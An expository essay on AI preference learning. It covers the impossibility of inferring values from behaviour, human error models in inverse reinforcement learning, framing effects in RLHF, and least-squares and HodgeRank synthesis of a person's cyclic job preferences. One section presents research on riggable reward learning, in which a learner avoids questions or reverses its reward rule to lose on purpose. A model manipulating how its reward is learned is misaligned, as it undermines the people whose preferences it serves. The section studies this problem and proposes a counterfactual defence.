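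When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R gives the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. A few extra lines of code turn π into any of the first three explanations in the table, so those three are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible pair and its opposite differ only by the two minus signs, so they are almost equally simple.

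This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has a one-letter name. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the conclusion.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because a sensible account of someone's mistakes has to include a lot of detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to say by how much, for each person, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its opposite would be nearly as simple and would lead a helper to do the reverse.

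Nobody thinks that Ana is trying to ruin her career and keeps failing. People routinely judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which they didn't learn from observation, such as that people usually prefer what they choose. A builder has to put some of these in by hand.

### Modelling a person's mistakes

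One way to do this is to write down the mistakes people commonly make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did so for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, the kind of discounting that led an agent to plan on Monday to wait for 30 units of money and then take 16 on Tuesday.

In their tasks, someone walks through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut store on the way. In the model, each place gives one utility immediately and another a step later. The agent divides any utility by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in steps and k measures impatience.

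Suppose that k = 1, that a donut is worth 10 at once and −8 a step later, and that a salad is worth 2 at once and 4 a step later. The salad is better overall, with a total of 6 against the donut's 2. Five steps before the donut store and seven before the café, the donut is worth 10/6 − 8/7 = 0.52 to Alice and the salad 2/8 + 4/9 = 0.69, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut store, with the café two steps further on, the donut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the salad 2/3 + 4/4 = 1.67. Evans and his coauthors call Alice Naive because she didn't foresee that her preference would change. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated. She foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the store.

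Their program works backwards from the route. It considers many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, impatience and amount of random error, and calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route. An agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

e^(α × expected utility of the action).

With α = 0 it chooses at random, and with a very large α it almost always takes the best action. Researchers call this pattern Boltzmann rationality. The program then uses Bayes' rule to find which agents are most probable.

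In one test, the same person went to the donut store on two trips out of three and made the long detour to the café on the other. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version that didn't model time-inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as random error.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two trips suggesting that the walker liked the café, and then rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In a second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips. The program and the people agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. For example, people suggested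 that Beth had been heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

50 people saw the three trips, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split, but it still suggests that many people don't just count visits.

Agreement with human judges shows that the program's normative assumptions match theirs, not that it identified what anyone really wanted. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard as a priority for future work. Their method avoids the impossibility result only because they excluded every agent that tends to choose the worse option. It could infer that a high salary tempts Ana as the donut tempts Alice, but only if the programmer had included that possibility.

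### What a wrong model of mistakes costs

No programmer will think of everything, so it matters how much harm an omission does. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this with simulated people in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. It compared a program given the correct model of each person's irrationality with one that always used Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference much more than any difference between the kinds of irrationality did, and some kinds even made preferences easier to infer.

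In one example, a person who can plan only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because she doesn't see a larger one further away. The program assumes she saw both and infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her. It would make the same mistake about Ana if she had turned down a research post without knowing it could become permanent.

Theorists disagree about how serious this is in general. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before a program draws false conclusions. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), found that a very slight error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gave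 a more hopeful result. Under certain conditions, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model reliably helps. These results are compatible because the hopeful one depends on assumptions about how people behave. To rely on it, a builder would need some reason to think that Ana fits those assumptions.

People may also still be learning what suits them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose choices become, on average, as good as the best she could have made. In general, such a learner's behaviour reveals only her preferred action in each situation. If Ana learns to choose research whenever it is available, we still don't know whether she likes teaching more than the corporate post, or by how much. The paper bounds the error when the learner's mistakes follow a Boltzmann-like pattern, but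 notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action.

Developers face a similar problem when they train AI systems on people's comparisons of two answers. They often use one number for how reliable people's judgements are. Some newer methods vary this number with the difficulty of the task, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that this still ignores the particular answers being compared. Ana may judge most pairs of jobs carefully and misjudge only those where one job description mentions a large salary. A single number for her reliability would give too much weight to her judgements of the pairs that mention a large salary and too little to the rest.

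### Looking for preferences in mental models

Armstrong's solution is to look at how a person reaches a decision. He and Mindermann illustrate it with a poker player who has a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may have called because she wants money and thinks, given the cards, that she will probably win, or because she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win and thinks, given his confidence, that she will probably lose.

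In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, but she takes the same action under both, through different reasoning. In one version she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half.

This is why Armstrong defines a partial preference as a judgement within a mental model. The impossibility result applies to behaviour alone, and mental models provide information beyond behaviour. But counting these judgements as preferences is itself a normative assumption, as he acknowledges. Nothing in Ana's brain identifies which judgements are preferences, so someone else could decide that only her choices count, or only the judgements she would defend in public.

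One reader of Armstrong's proposal went further, arguing that people are collections of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified description of them. Once a builder has chosen the description and the method, there are no "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong preferred to say that people have no consistent preferences and that the machine should look for a good approximation. Still, the reader has a point, because two builders with different descriptions of Ana could each claim to have approximated her preferences well, and examining her brain wouldn't show which of them was right.

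The builder also needs a format for recording the judgements. Armstrong replaced his first definition with one that allowed so many different structures that turning them into utilities became complicated. In *Toy model piece #4*, he settled on a format that pairs a rule for changing one feature of a world with the judgement that the world was better before the change.

For Ana's interest in money, the rule could be "the same job at £1,000 less a year". Applying it repeatedly produces a chain of worlds, from the best-paid version of a job to the worst-paid. Each job has its own chain, and the rule doesn't compare worlds in different chains, such as a badly paid research post and a well-paid corporate one. When a reader asked how the format could handle a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, Armstrong replied that he would record it as two preferences.

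### Connecting mental symbols to the world

Even if we could observe every step of Ana's thinking, we would still have to work out what each step was about. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. We can infer what the poker player wants from her reasoning only if the quantity we have labelled "chance of winning" is her estimate of that chance.

Armstrong proposes testing such labels by prediction. If some pattern in Ana's brain represents salary, then knowing its state should help us predict the salaries of the jobs she is looking at. A sufficiently contrived combination of brain signals will match almost anything, so he would exclude overly complicated patterns to reduce the risk of overfitting.

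The match doesn't have to be perfect when Ana is thinking about ordinary situations, because salary, security and status usually go together and it rarely matters which of them her thought is about. Armstrong calls such a group of associated ideas a web of connotations. For example, people who want "natural" products often assume that these are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. The builder doesn't need to find out which of the associated ideas matters unless a situation involves some of them without the others, as when Ana considers a very well-paid job that could end at any moment.

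Some concepts are much harder to connect to the world. Another reader valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and doubted that standard machine learning could find out. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet do this and said the difficulty was a symbol grounding problem. This leaves a gap in the proposal that affects many people's strongest moral preferences.

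Unconscious attitudes cause a different difficulty, because people want to lose some mistaken fears and keep others. Someone who is afraid of flying may wish that she weren't, which gives the builder a reason to discount the fear. But most people who enjoy roller coasters know that the rides are safe and still wouldn't want them to feel safe.

Brain scans can't identify partial preferences today, so a builder would mostly have to ask people about them. Armstrong accepts what people say as a good substitute when they are likely to be truthful about their thoughts. He would also draw on psychology and on people's ability to understand others by assuming that others think like them.

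### One-step hypotheticals

Ana isn't thinking about most of her preferences at any given moment. While she reads a job description, her views on music and politics are, as Armstrong puts it, "accessible but not accessed". Similarly, much of what a translator knows comes to mind only when she has a sentence to translate.

To reach such preferences, Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he imagines a short intervention, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, that makes a person think about a situation and judge it. Her judgement counts even if she doesn't voice it. Each intervention has to be one that could happen within a short period, perhaps a week, and has to be the first in that period. Ana's reaction to a question about the monastery is therefore the one she would have if nobody had already asked her twenty questions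 about religion.

The questions can be about things she has never considered. One of Armstrong's examples is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers discovered a living tribe of them. But a question mustn't come with a long argument or put her in an unusual state of mind. This restriction distinguishes the method from asking what she would think after years of ideal reflection. If a question sets off a long chain of reasoning, her answer probably combines several partial preferences, which the builder should separate.

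Some preferences are conditional, and these could bring long arguments back into the process. For example, Ana might want to adopt any view for which she hears a convincing case. Armstrong would accept a conditional preference only if its condition can be met with a small amount of information that is unlikely to manipulate her. A preference may also have a condition that nobody has noticed. A commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences* gave the example of someone who prefers an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. Armstrong treats this as a single preference that depends on circumstances. The commenter accepted that but still worried that other preferences could have hidden conditions, since even this simple one did.

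Armstrong records each judgement as a single number, whose sign shows which situation the person prefers and whose size is the weight. Only the relative sizes matter, so doubling all of Ana's strengths would change nothing. He admits that the size is hard to define. Asking for it directly, as in Ana's table, assumes that she uses the same scale throughout.

He would also give less weight to judgements about extreme situations, such as heaven, hell or a world of conscious plants. A person's usual associations may not hold there, and it isn't clear that a conscious plant would still be a plant in her sense of the word. Some of these judgements rest on factual mistakes, such as expecting a great success to satisfy one for ever.

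The builder chooses to apply the reduction even if the person is completely certain, and this would reduce the influence of a devout person's strongest convictions about heaven. Armstrong doesn't give a formula for the size of the reduction or for how extreme a situation must be. A year in a monastery might count as extreme for Ana but ordinary for her cousin who grew up next to one.

### How asking shapes the answer

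The same person often gives different answers to what looks like the same question. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this in 1971 when they offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer gamble but asked for more money to give up the riskier one. If a higher price shows a stronger preference, then which gamble these people preferred depended on whether they were asked to choose or to set a price.

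Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing only the order of questions changed how people described their own values. They use this to argue against letting each person say which of her own choices were irrational, because her answer would also depend on how she was asked.

Armstrong observed the effect in himself when he ranked the *Star Wars* films. He was always sure that *The Empire Strikes Back* was the best and *The Phantom Menace* the worst, but says the rest of the order didn't exist until he worked it out. *Rogue One* could have gone in several places, depending on whether he emphasised its exciting story or its characters' emotional development. He placed *The Rise of Skywalker* lower than he felt it belonged because he was going to publish the list and didn't think he could defend a higher place. When he compared films in pairs, he found circular preferences, which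 he had to remove, and he tied the films he found hardest to compare. He concluded that in another mood he would have ranked the films in a substantially different order.

This is one man's account of a low-stakes choice, but Ana would have to do the same thing if asked to rank the monastery against the three posts. It also suggests trusting the parts of her answer that stay stable. Armstrong expected his judgements about the best and worst films to stay the same when his mood changed, and a builder could check whether Ana's judgements are as stable by asking her on different days and in different words.

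*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, provides controlled evidence. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's comparisons, so it needs a model of what people are comparing. Someone comparing two short clips of a delivery van might look at the points each van collects during the clip, or at how well each one is driven. These can differ, as in a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket may have been a bad decision either way.

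The researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules, so that participants had the same goal. Then they tried to change how participants compared the clips:

- Some participants saw the points collected, or a measure of how far the driving fell short of the best possible. Each group of about 40 moved towards the standard it was shown.
- Others learned to calculate one of the two measures. Both groups of 10 moved towards the standard they had learned. When a further 20 people learned a measure in one game and used it in another, only those who had learned to count points moved significantly, perhaps because the other calculation was tiring.
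- For the rest, the researchers changed only the question, with 9 people in each group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards counting points, compared with "Which path do you prefer?". "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

In a version of the game with an element of chance, wording meant to promote a third standard instead moved people significantly towards judging the driving. Most groups were small, so the effect sizes are uncertain. Still, the programs usually learned the scoring rules better from people steered towards the standard that the program assumed, though in one case teaching people to count points made the results worse.

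Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could tell whether steering helped because they had written the scoring rules themselves. Ana has no such rules, so if a builder trains her to compare jobs by long-term prospects, her answers may become more consistent, but nobody will know whether they now express her preferences more clearly or have replaced them with the builder's. The researchers also left out every comparison that a participant had marked "can't tell", which for Ana would be the gaps in her preferences.

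### When a learner gains from rigging the answers

So far the questioner has influenced the answers by accident. A machine that learns Ana's preferences and is rewarded for satisfying them would have an incentive to influence her answers on purpose. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent he asks first. Banking is easier, so he will score 10 if his goal is to be a banker and 1 if it is to be a doctor.

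Suppose he knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor". If he wants the highest score, he asks his mother. Now suppose that asking her loses him 1 point, whichever goal he ends up with. He still asks her, because he would score 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor, even though asking his father would be better whichever of the two careers was his goal.

The paper calls a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change the reward function that it should expect to end up with. For an unriggable process,

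the sum, over all possible histories, of (probability of the history) × (reward function learned from it)

is the same whatever the learner does. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child's process is unriggable. Whichever parent he asks, he can expect half of one reward function and half of the other.

But even an unriggable process can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns a point if the other side wins. White and black are equally likely to be the rewarded side either way, so the process is unriggable. The program will still reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

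To prevent this, the process has to be uninfluenceable, meaning the right reward function depends only on facts the learner can't change. The child's process would be uninfluenceable if his parents always agreed, because whichever parent he asked, he would only learn something that was already true.

Armstrong and his coauthors show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. A machine told to follow the instructions that somebody will put in an envelope in an hour can write those instructions itself. It gains nothing by doing so if we instead tell it to follow the instructions that would have been in the envelope had we never switched it on. The researchers tested the idea in a simulated version of the child's choice, where the correct goal was whatever the mother would say and the agent lost 0.1 points for each step.

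| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner did | Its score by the correct goal | Score of the counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the learner knows it | Walked to the mother for an answer that it could already predict | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the learner knows it | Avoided asking and went for the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asked the father, who was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

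The counterfactual learner was bound to do well by this measure, because the researchers used its rule to define the correct goal. The ordinary learner's behaviour is more informative. It avoided a question because it could predict the answer and would have scored lower after hearing it. A machine that could easily arrange corporate careers might similarly never ask Ana about her wish not to be influenced by salary.

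A counterfactual rule for Ana would use the answers she would have given this week if the machine had never contacted her. That removes the incentive to rig them and fits well with one-step hypotheticals, which also ask for her first reaction. But Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The builder therefore has to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as Ana, and has less freedom to let her correct the process later.

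### Predicting answers to questions nobody asks

The counterfactual rule depends on answers Ana never gives. One-step hypotheticals do too, because each question has to be the first of the week and there are far too many to ask. Armstrong would therefore have an AI system estimate the answers.

*One-step hypothetical preferences* predicts that these answers will contradict one another more often than answers to everyday questions do, depending on the wording and timing. It also suggests that the contradictions won't be random and that their pattern carries information. But even if the system predicts Ana's answers accurately, the builder still has to decide which answer to use when she would give two different ones.

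The builder should therefore ask such a system for more than one prediction about the monastery. It could predict Ana's answer after each of several descriptions, some emphasising the silence and others the cold. If the predictions agree, and a few real questions to Ana confirm them, she probably has a preference that she hasn't yet noticed. If they change with the description, they don't fill the gap in her table, even if each one is correct.

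## Combining conflicting judgements on one scale

Ana prefers research to teaching with strength 4, teaching to the corporate post with strength 2, and the corporate post to research with strength 3. No set of utilities can match all three strengths, so the builder needs a rule for how much to adjust each one. Such a rule is easiest to explain if we leave out, for now, her wish not to be influenced by salary.

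### Why Armstrong stopped adding up utilities

Armstrong's first rule turned each partial preference into a small utility function and added them together. For example, a preference for A over B with a weight of 1 added half a point to A, took half a point from B and left every other option at zero. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, he explained why he had abandoned this rule. His example has five comparisons, each with a weight of 1: A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D and B over E. The totals are as follows.

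| Option | Wins | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −½ |
| E | 0 | 1 | −½ |

A and B tie, although the person said that A was better, because she also ranked B above D and E, which she never compared with A. If she ranked B above a sixth option too, B would overtake A. The builder could ask her to compare A with D, but she might just infer her answer from having ranked A above B and B above D, in which case it would add no new information.

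Armstrong's second complaint was about double counting. If a person has said only that A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C is 1. If they then say that A beats C, the gap doubles to 2, even though that preference already followed from their first two answers. It would make more sense for the third answer to limit the gap, because they have now said that they prefer A to C with a strength of only 1.

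### Least-squares synthesis

The new rule treats each weight as a distance. If someone has compared two options with each other and with nothing else, the gap between their utilities is the weight of that comparison. When comparisons conflict, the rule chooses the utilities that minimise

the sum, over all comparisons, of w × (w − gap)²,

where w is the weight of the comparison and the gap is the utility of the option it favours minus the utility of the other. Armstrong calls this sum the energy. We can picture each comparison as a spring with a natural length of w, which resists being stretched or squashed. Statisticians would call the method weighted least squares.

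The weight appears twice. Inside the bracket, it gives the size of the gap, and outside, it determines how much an error in that gap matters. Armstrong accepts that these could be different quantities but thinks that in humans they usually go together. Exceptions are easy to find, though. For example, someone can be completely sure that a flat is slightly better than an identical one costing £5 more a month, but because the gap is small, the formula would give very little weight to an error in this judgement.

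A single partial preference can also cover many pairs, as Ana's interest in money covers a chain of salaries. Armstrong averages the errors within each partial preference before he adds the averages together, so a long chain doesn't count for more than a single comparison.

To see how the rule deals with double counting, take A over B, B over C and A over C, all with a weight of 1. The first two gaps must be equal by symmetry. If each is g, the sum to minimise is

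2(1 − g)² + (1 − 2g)²,

which is smallest when g = 2/3. The gap from A to C is therefore 4/3. Without the third comparison it would be 2, and with only the third it would be 1. Adding B over D and B over E to complete Armstrong's example puts D and E exactly 1 below B and leaves A above B.

For Ana, we can set teaching to 0 and write r for research and c for the corporate post. The sum to minimise is

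4(4 − r)² + 2(2 + c)² + 3(3 − c + r)².

At the minimum, a small change in r or c makes no difference to the sum, which gives two equations:

7r − 3c = 7
5c − 3r = 5

The solution is r = 25/13 (about 1.92) and c = 28/13 (about 2.15). The corporate post comes first, research a close second and teaching last.

| Judgement | Strength | Gap in the solution | Shortfall | Strength × shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
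| Research over teaching | 4 | 1.92 | 2.08 | 8.31 |
| Teaching over corporate | 2 | −2.15 | 4.15 | 8.31 |
| Corporate over research | 3 | 0.23 | 2.77 | 8.31 |

The shortfalls in the last column must total 9 whatever numbers we choose, because Ana's strengths add up to 9 around the cycle and the gaps add up to 0. Least squares divides this total in inverse proportion to the strengths, so her weakest judgement, teaching over the corporate post, gets the largest share and is reversed. The corporate post wins because that was the only judgement against it.

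It wins by only 0.23, though. If Ana had reported a strength of 5 instead of 4 for research over teaching, research would have come first, also by 0.23. Few people could say with confidence whether a preference of theirs was a 4 or a 5.

### How much of the cycle is consistent

HodgeRank, a closely related statistical method, also measures how far to trust the result. Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed it in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) to rank things like films and websites from many people's incomplete ratings. It finds scores whose differences come as close as possible to the reported comparisons. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) shows a variant ranking 17,770 films from about 100 million ratings.

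The weights in HodgeRank usually count how many people compared a pair, although Jiang and colleagues allow other choices, including the importance of the comparison. Armstrong's rule corresponds to using the strength as the weight. If we count each of Ana's comparisons once instead, HodgeRank splits her strengths into two parts. In the order research over teaching, teaching over corporate, corporate over research, they are

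(4, 2, 3) = (1, −1, 0) + (3, 3, 3).

The first part is consistent, since utilities of 1 for research, 0 for teaching and 1 for the corporate post produce those gaps. The second part is purely circular, with each post beating the next by 3, so it gives no reason to put any of them first. The corporate post and research would therefore tie if the strengths were used only once. The corporate post's narrow lead in Armstrong's solution comes entirely from using them a second time, as weights.

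The consistent and circular parts are orthogonal, so their squared strengths add up to the total. That total is 4² + 2² + 3² = 29, with 2 from the consistent part and 27 from the circular part, so only about 7% of the squared strength is consistent. With Armstrong's weights the figure is 24%, which is still low.

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the leftover part a "certificate of reliability" and say that when it is large, there may be no reasonable overall ranking. By that standard, Ana's three answers don't support one, and a builder who reports the figures 1.92 and 2.15 should report the 7% with them. Jiang and colleagues don't regard the circular part as mere noise, since even one person can produce cycles if she judges by several criteria. Most of what Ana said may therefore be true of her and still be useless for ranking the posts.

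With a longer list, the circular part can also show which parts of a ranking to trust. In their example, a group of food lovers may have no settled order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but almost all of them prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistency then lies mostly in small cycles among similar items, and the broad ranking is sound. Larger cycles are more serious. If someone has compared only some of the pairs, her preferences can be consistent within every set of three she has fully compared and still form a cycle of six options.

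Armstrong's old method of adding up utilities goes wrong when comparisons are missing. If someone has compared every pair of options and all comparisons count equally, HodgeRank scores each option by its average margin over the others, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. Armstrong's totals are then proportional to HodgeRank's scores. In his example, however, the person had made only five of the ten possible comparisons.

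### Filling the gaps

Least squares determines the gap between two options only if a chain of comparisons links them. No chain links the monastery to the three posts, so least squares can't place it relative to them. By default, Armstrong shifts each unlinked group of options up or down until all the groups have the same average. The three posts average (0 + 1.92 + 2.15)/3 = 1.36, so the monastery, a group of one, also gets 1.36.

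That places it above teaching and below the other two posts, though Ana never compared it with any of them. Its position depends on which posts happen to be on the list. Suppose we add a call-centre job, and Ana prefers teaching to it with a strength of 10. The utilities of the original posts don't change, but the average falls to −1.48 and the monastery drops below teaching, although Ana has told us nothing new about the monastery.

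Armstrong's reason for the default is that the builder has no information to distinguish one group from another. A reader objected that this can equate good worlds with bad ones. Someone might think that more social connection is better when everyone has enough food, water and shelter, and that she would want a good social safety net if she lived in extreme poverty. These judgements concern completely different worlds, so they form two unlinked groups, and the rule gives life in poverty the same average utility as life with every need met. Armstrong replied that the builder should add a third preference that ranks extreme poverty below having one's needs met.

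The reply works when somebody notices that the preference is missing. If nobody does, the default produces a number that looks just like the others. For this reason, Armstrong got what he called "very odd values" when he applied the rule to an invented sorting robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*.

Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, instead lists every ranking that fits what the person has said and takes a vote among them. In his basic case, someone prefers A+ to a slightly worse A but can't rank either against B. Three strict rankings fit, and A+ comes first in two of them, so she should choose A+. Ana ranks the corporate post above research and research above teaching, and the monastery could go in any of four places in that order. The corporate post comes first in three of the four resulting rankings, so it wins the vote.

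This gives a decision without inventing a utility for the monastery, but it doesn't remove the artefact. Adding the call-centre job creates a fifth possible ranking, which also puts the corporate post first, so each bad job added to the list shrinks the monastery's share of the vote. Kaivanto gives each ranking one vote because he thinks there is too little information to weight them, but equal weights are also an assumption.

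Another approach is to work out the missing comparison from judgements about particular features. McGeachie (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, gives an algorithm for preferences that hold when all else is equal. For example, someone hiring a computer science tutor might prefer one with an A in software engineering to one without, if the two are otherwise alike. If Ana has preferences of this kind about silence, company and free time, the algorithm could use them to rank the monastery against the posts. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of features, and 20 yes-or-no features already give over a million combinations. It is shorter if some groups of features don't affect how much the others matter.

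It is simpler to fill a single gap by asking Ana. If she says she prefers the monastery to teaching with a strength of 1, least squares puts the monastery at exactly 1 and leaves the posts where they were. Until she answers, the builder should leave the monastery's utility open by keeping a set of functions, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok do, because using 1.36 would hide the fact that nobody has asked her.

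### Testing the numbers with a gamble

McGeachie's utilities only rank outcomes, and he doesn't consider gambles. Ana's numbers come from strengths of preference, and we don't yet know whether they are also vNM utilities.

One question is enough to test this. On this scale, research is 25/28, or 89%, of the way from teaching to the corporate post. The numbers are therefore vNM utilities only if Ana is indifferent between the research post for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of the corporate post and an 11% chance of teaching. The builder can vary the chances in the gamble until she is indifferent, then check whether the chance of the corporate post is 89%.

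Getting this wrong would affect how a machine acts for her. A machine that maximised this function would give up a research post she already had for a 90% chance of the corporate post and a 10% chance of teaching, because 0.9 × 2.15 = 1.94 is slightly more than 1.92. A cautious person might be horrified to lose a secure post for a probable but slight improvement and a one-in-ten risk of the post she likes least.

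Suppose Ana is indifferent only when the chance reaches 97%. The builder can then keep the order and raise research to 0.97 × 2.15 = 2.09. With more options, each one between the best and the worst needs a gamble like this. The builder could also use a few gambles to fit a curve that converts strengths into utilities, and test it on a gamble left out of the fitting. The answers will also have errors, since they can depend on how the builder asks, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found.

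The builder should first check for a more basic failure, which is that Ana may reject the order that least squares produced. The function implies that she would rather have a 90% chance of the corporate post than an 80% chance, with teaching as the alternative in both cases. But she told us that she prefers teaching to the corporate post, and if she meant it, she will choose the 80% chance because she rejects the order, not because she is cautious. No conversion curve can fix this, because it would have to give lower utilities to the options that the function ranks higher. The builder then has to go back to the cycle.

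Ana's answers about gambles may also conflict with one another, for instance by violating independence. *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) shows how to extract the largest part of a person's preferences that is transitive, satisfies independence and fits the original preferences in a certain way. Such a part always exists, but it can leave many gambles unranked. If Ana's answers do conflict, a set of utility functions will describe that part better than any single function could.

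### Rules that use only the order

The builder may decide that the strengths of Ana's preferences are too unreliable to use. Economists usually have no such strengths, only records of what people chose, and they have developed several rules for repairing inconsistent choices.

Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 to delete as few observations as possible to make the rest consistent. Deleting any one of Ana's three judgements is enough, but each choice leaves a different post in first place. She could break the tie by deleting the weakest of the three, her preference for teaching over the corporate post. The other two judgements then fit exactly on one scale, with teaching at 0, research at 4 and the corporate post at 7.

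We get the same numbers from Armstrong's formula if we replace the squared errors with their absolute sizes, because the total is then smallest when all 9 points of shortfall fall on the weakest judgement. The order is the same as under least squares, but the corporate post now leads research by 3 instead of 0.23. Jiang and colleagues note that absolute errors make the result less sensitive to an occasional wild answer. So deletion suits a case where two of Ana's answers are accurate and the third was a slip. If all three are partly right, least squares is more sensible because it adjusts each of them a little. Least squares is also much easier to compute for a long list, since nobody knows a fast general method for finding the smallest set of judgements to delete.

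Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, consider how bad each mistake was as well as how many there were. To score a possible ranking, their swaps index counts, for each choice the person made, the available options ranked above the one she took. It multiplies each count by how often she made that choice and adds up the results. The best ranking is the one with the lowest total. Picking the second-best job from a list of ten counts as 1, and picking the worst counts as 9. Houtman and Maks would treat each as one observation to delete.

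When every choice is between two options, a mistake can only count as 1, so the swaps index has the same three-way tie for Ana. The builder could break the tie by offering her all three posts at once. Suppose she takes research. If we count each of her four choices equally, the ranking research > teaching > corporate needs 1 swap, corporate > research > teaching needs 2, and teaching > corporate > research needs 3. If she had taken another post, the ranking with that post on top would have won. Her whole ranking would then depend on a single answer, which may be no more reliable than the three that formed the cycle.

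Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that the index can recover a person's true preferences from imperfect choices. The main condition is that when any two options are both available, she chooses the better one more often. This holds in several standard models of error, such as models where people misjudge each option by a random amount or occasionally pick one at random. It can fail when people overlook good options. Lu and Netzer extended the theorem to shoppers choosing among infinitely many combinations of goods, and found that the condition they needed holds in some models of error and fails in others.

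Ana may not meet this condition. If a high salary tempts her nearly every time, she will usually choose the corporate post over research even if research is better for her, and the index will record the temptation as her preference. Like inverse reinforcement learning, the method gives the right answer only if the builder's assumption about her mistakes is right.

The transitive core, which Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, developed for people whose mistakes make their choices intransitive, is more cautious. It ranks x above y only if x does at least as well as y in comparison with every option z:

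- if y is at least as good as z, so is x;
- if z is at least as good as x, it is also at least as good as y.

The core doesn't rank research above teaching, because teaching beats the corporate post and research doesn't. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so the core leaves all three posts unranked against each other. If Ana also said that each of them was better than the call-centre job, the core would keep those three judgements. The core is useful for finding the preferences that the cycle doesn't affect, but it can't choose between the posts in the cycle.

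The core also ignores how often someone makes each choice, so it can contradict the swaps index. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, a person nearly always chooses x over y and y over z when offered two options. Occasionally she chooses y when all three are available, or z over x. The swaps index ranks x first, then y, then z, but the core places y above x. If the few odd choices were mistakes, the swaps index is the better guide.

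### Putting separate scores on one scale

So far Ana has compared whole posts. Suppose she finds it easier to score each post separately for interest and for pay, and the builder has to add the two sets of scores. Each set has its own scale, so the builder must first normalise them, which means stretching or shrinking them until they are comparable. The usual methods of normalising can give different results.

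| | Research | Teaching | Corporate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total after equalising the ranges | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total after equalising the standard deviations | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.45 |

Range normalisation divides each set of scores by the difference between its best and worst, which leaves research tied with the corporate post. Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, and puts the corporate post first. The pay scores have a smaller standard deviation because teaching's pay is in the middle, so dividing by it enlarges them more. The choice between research and the corporate post therefore depends on how well teaching pays.

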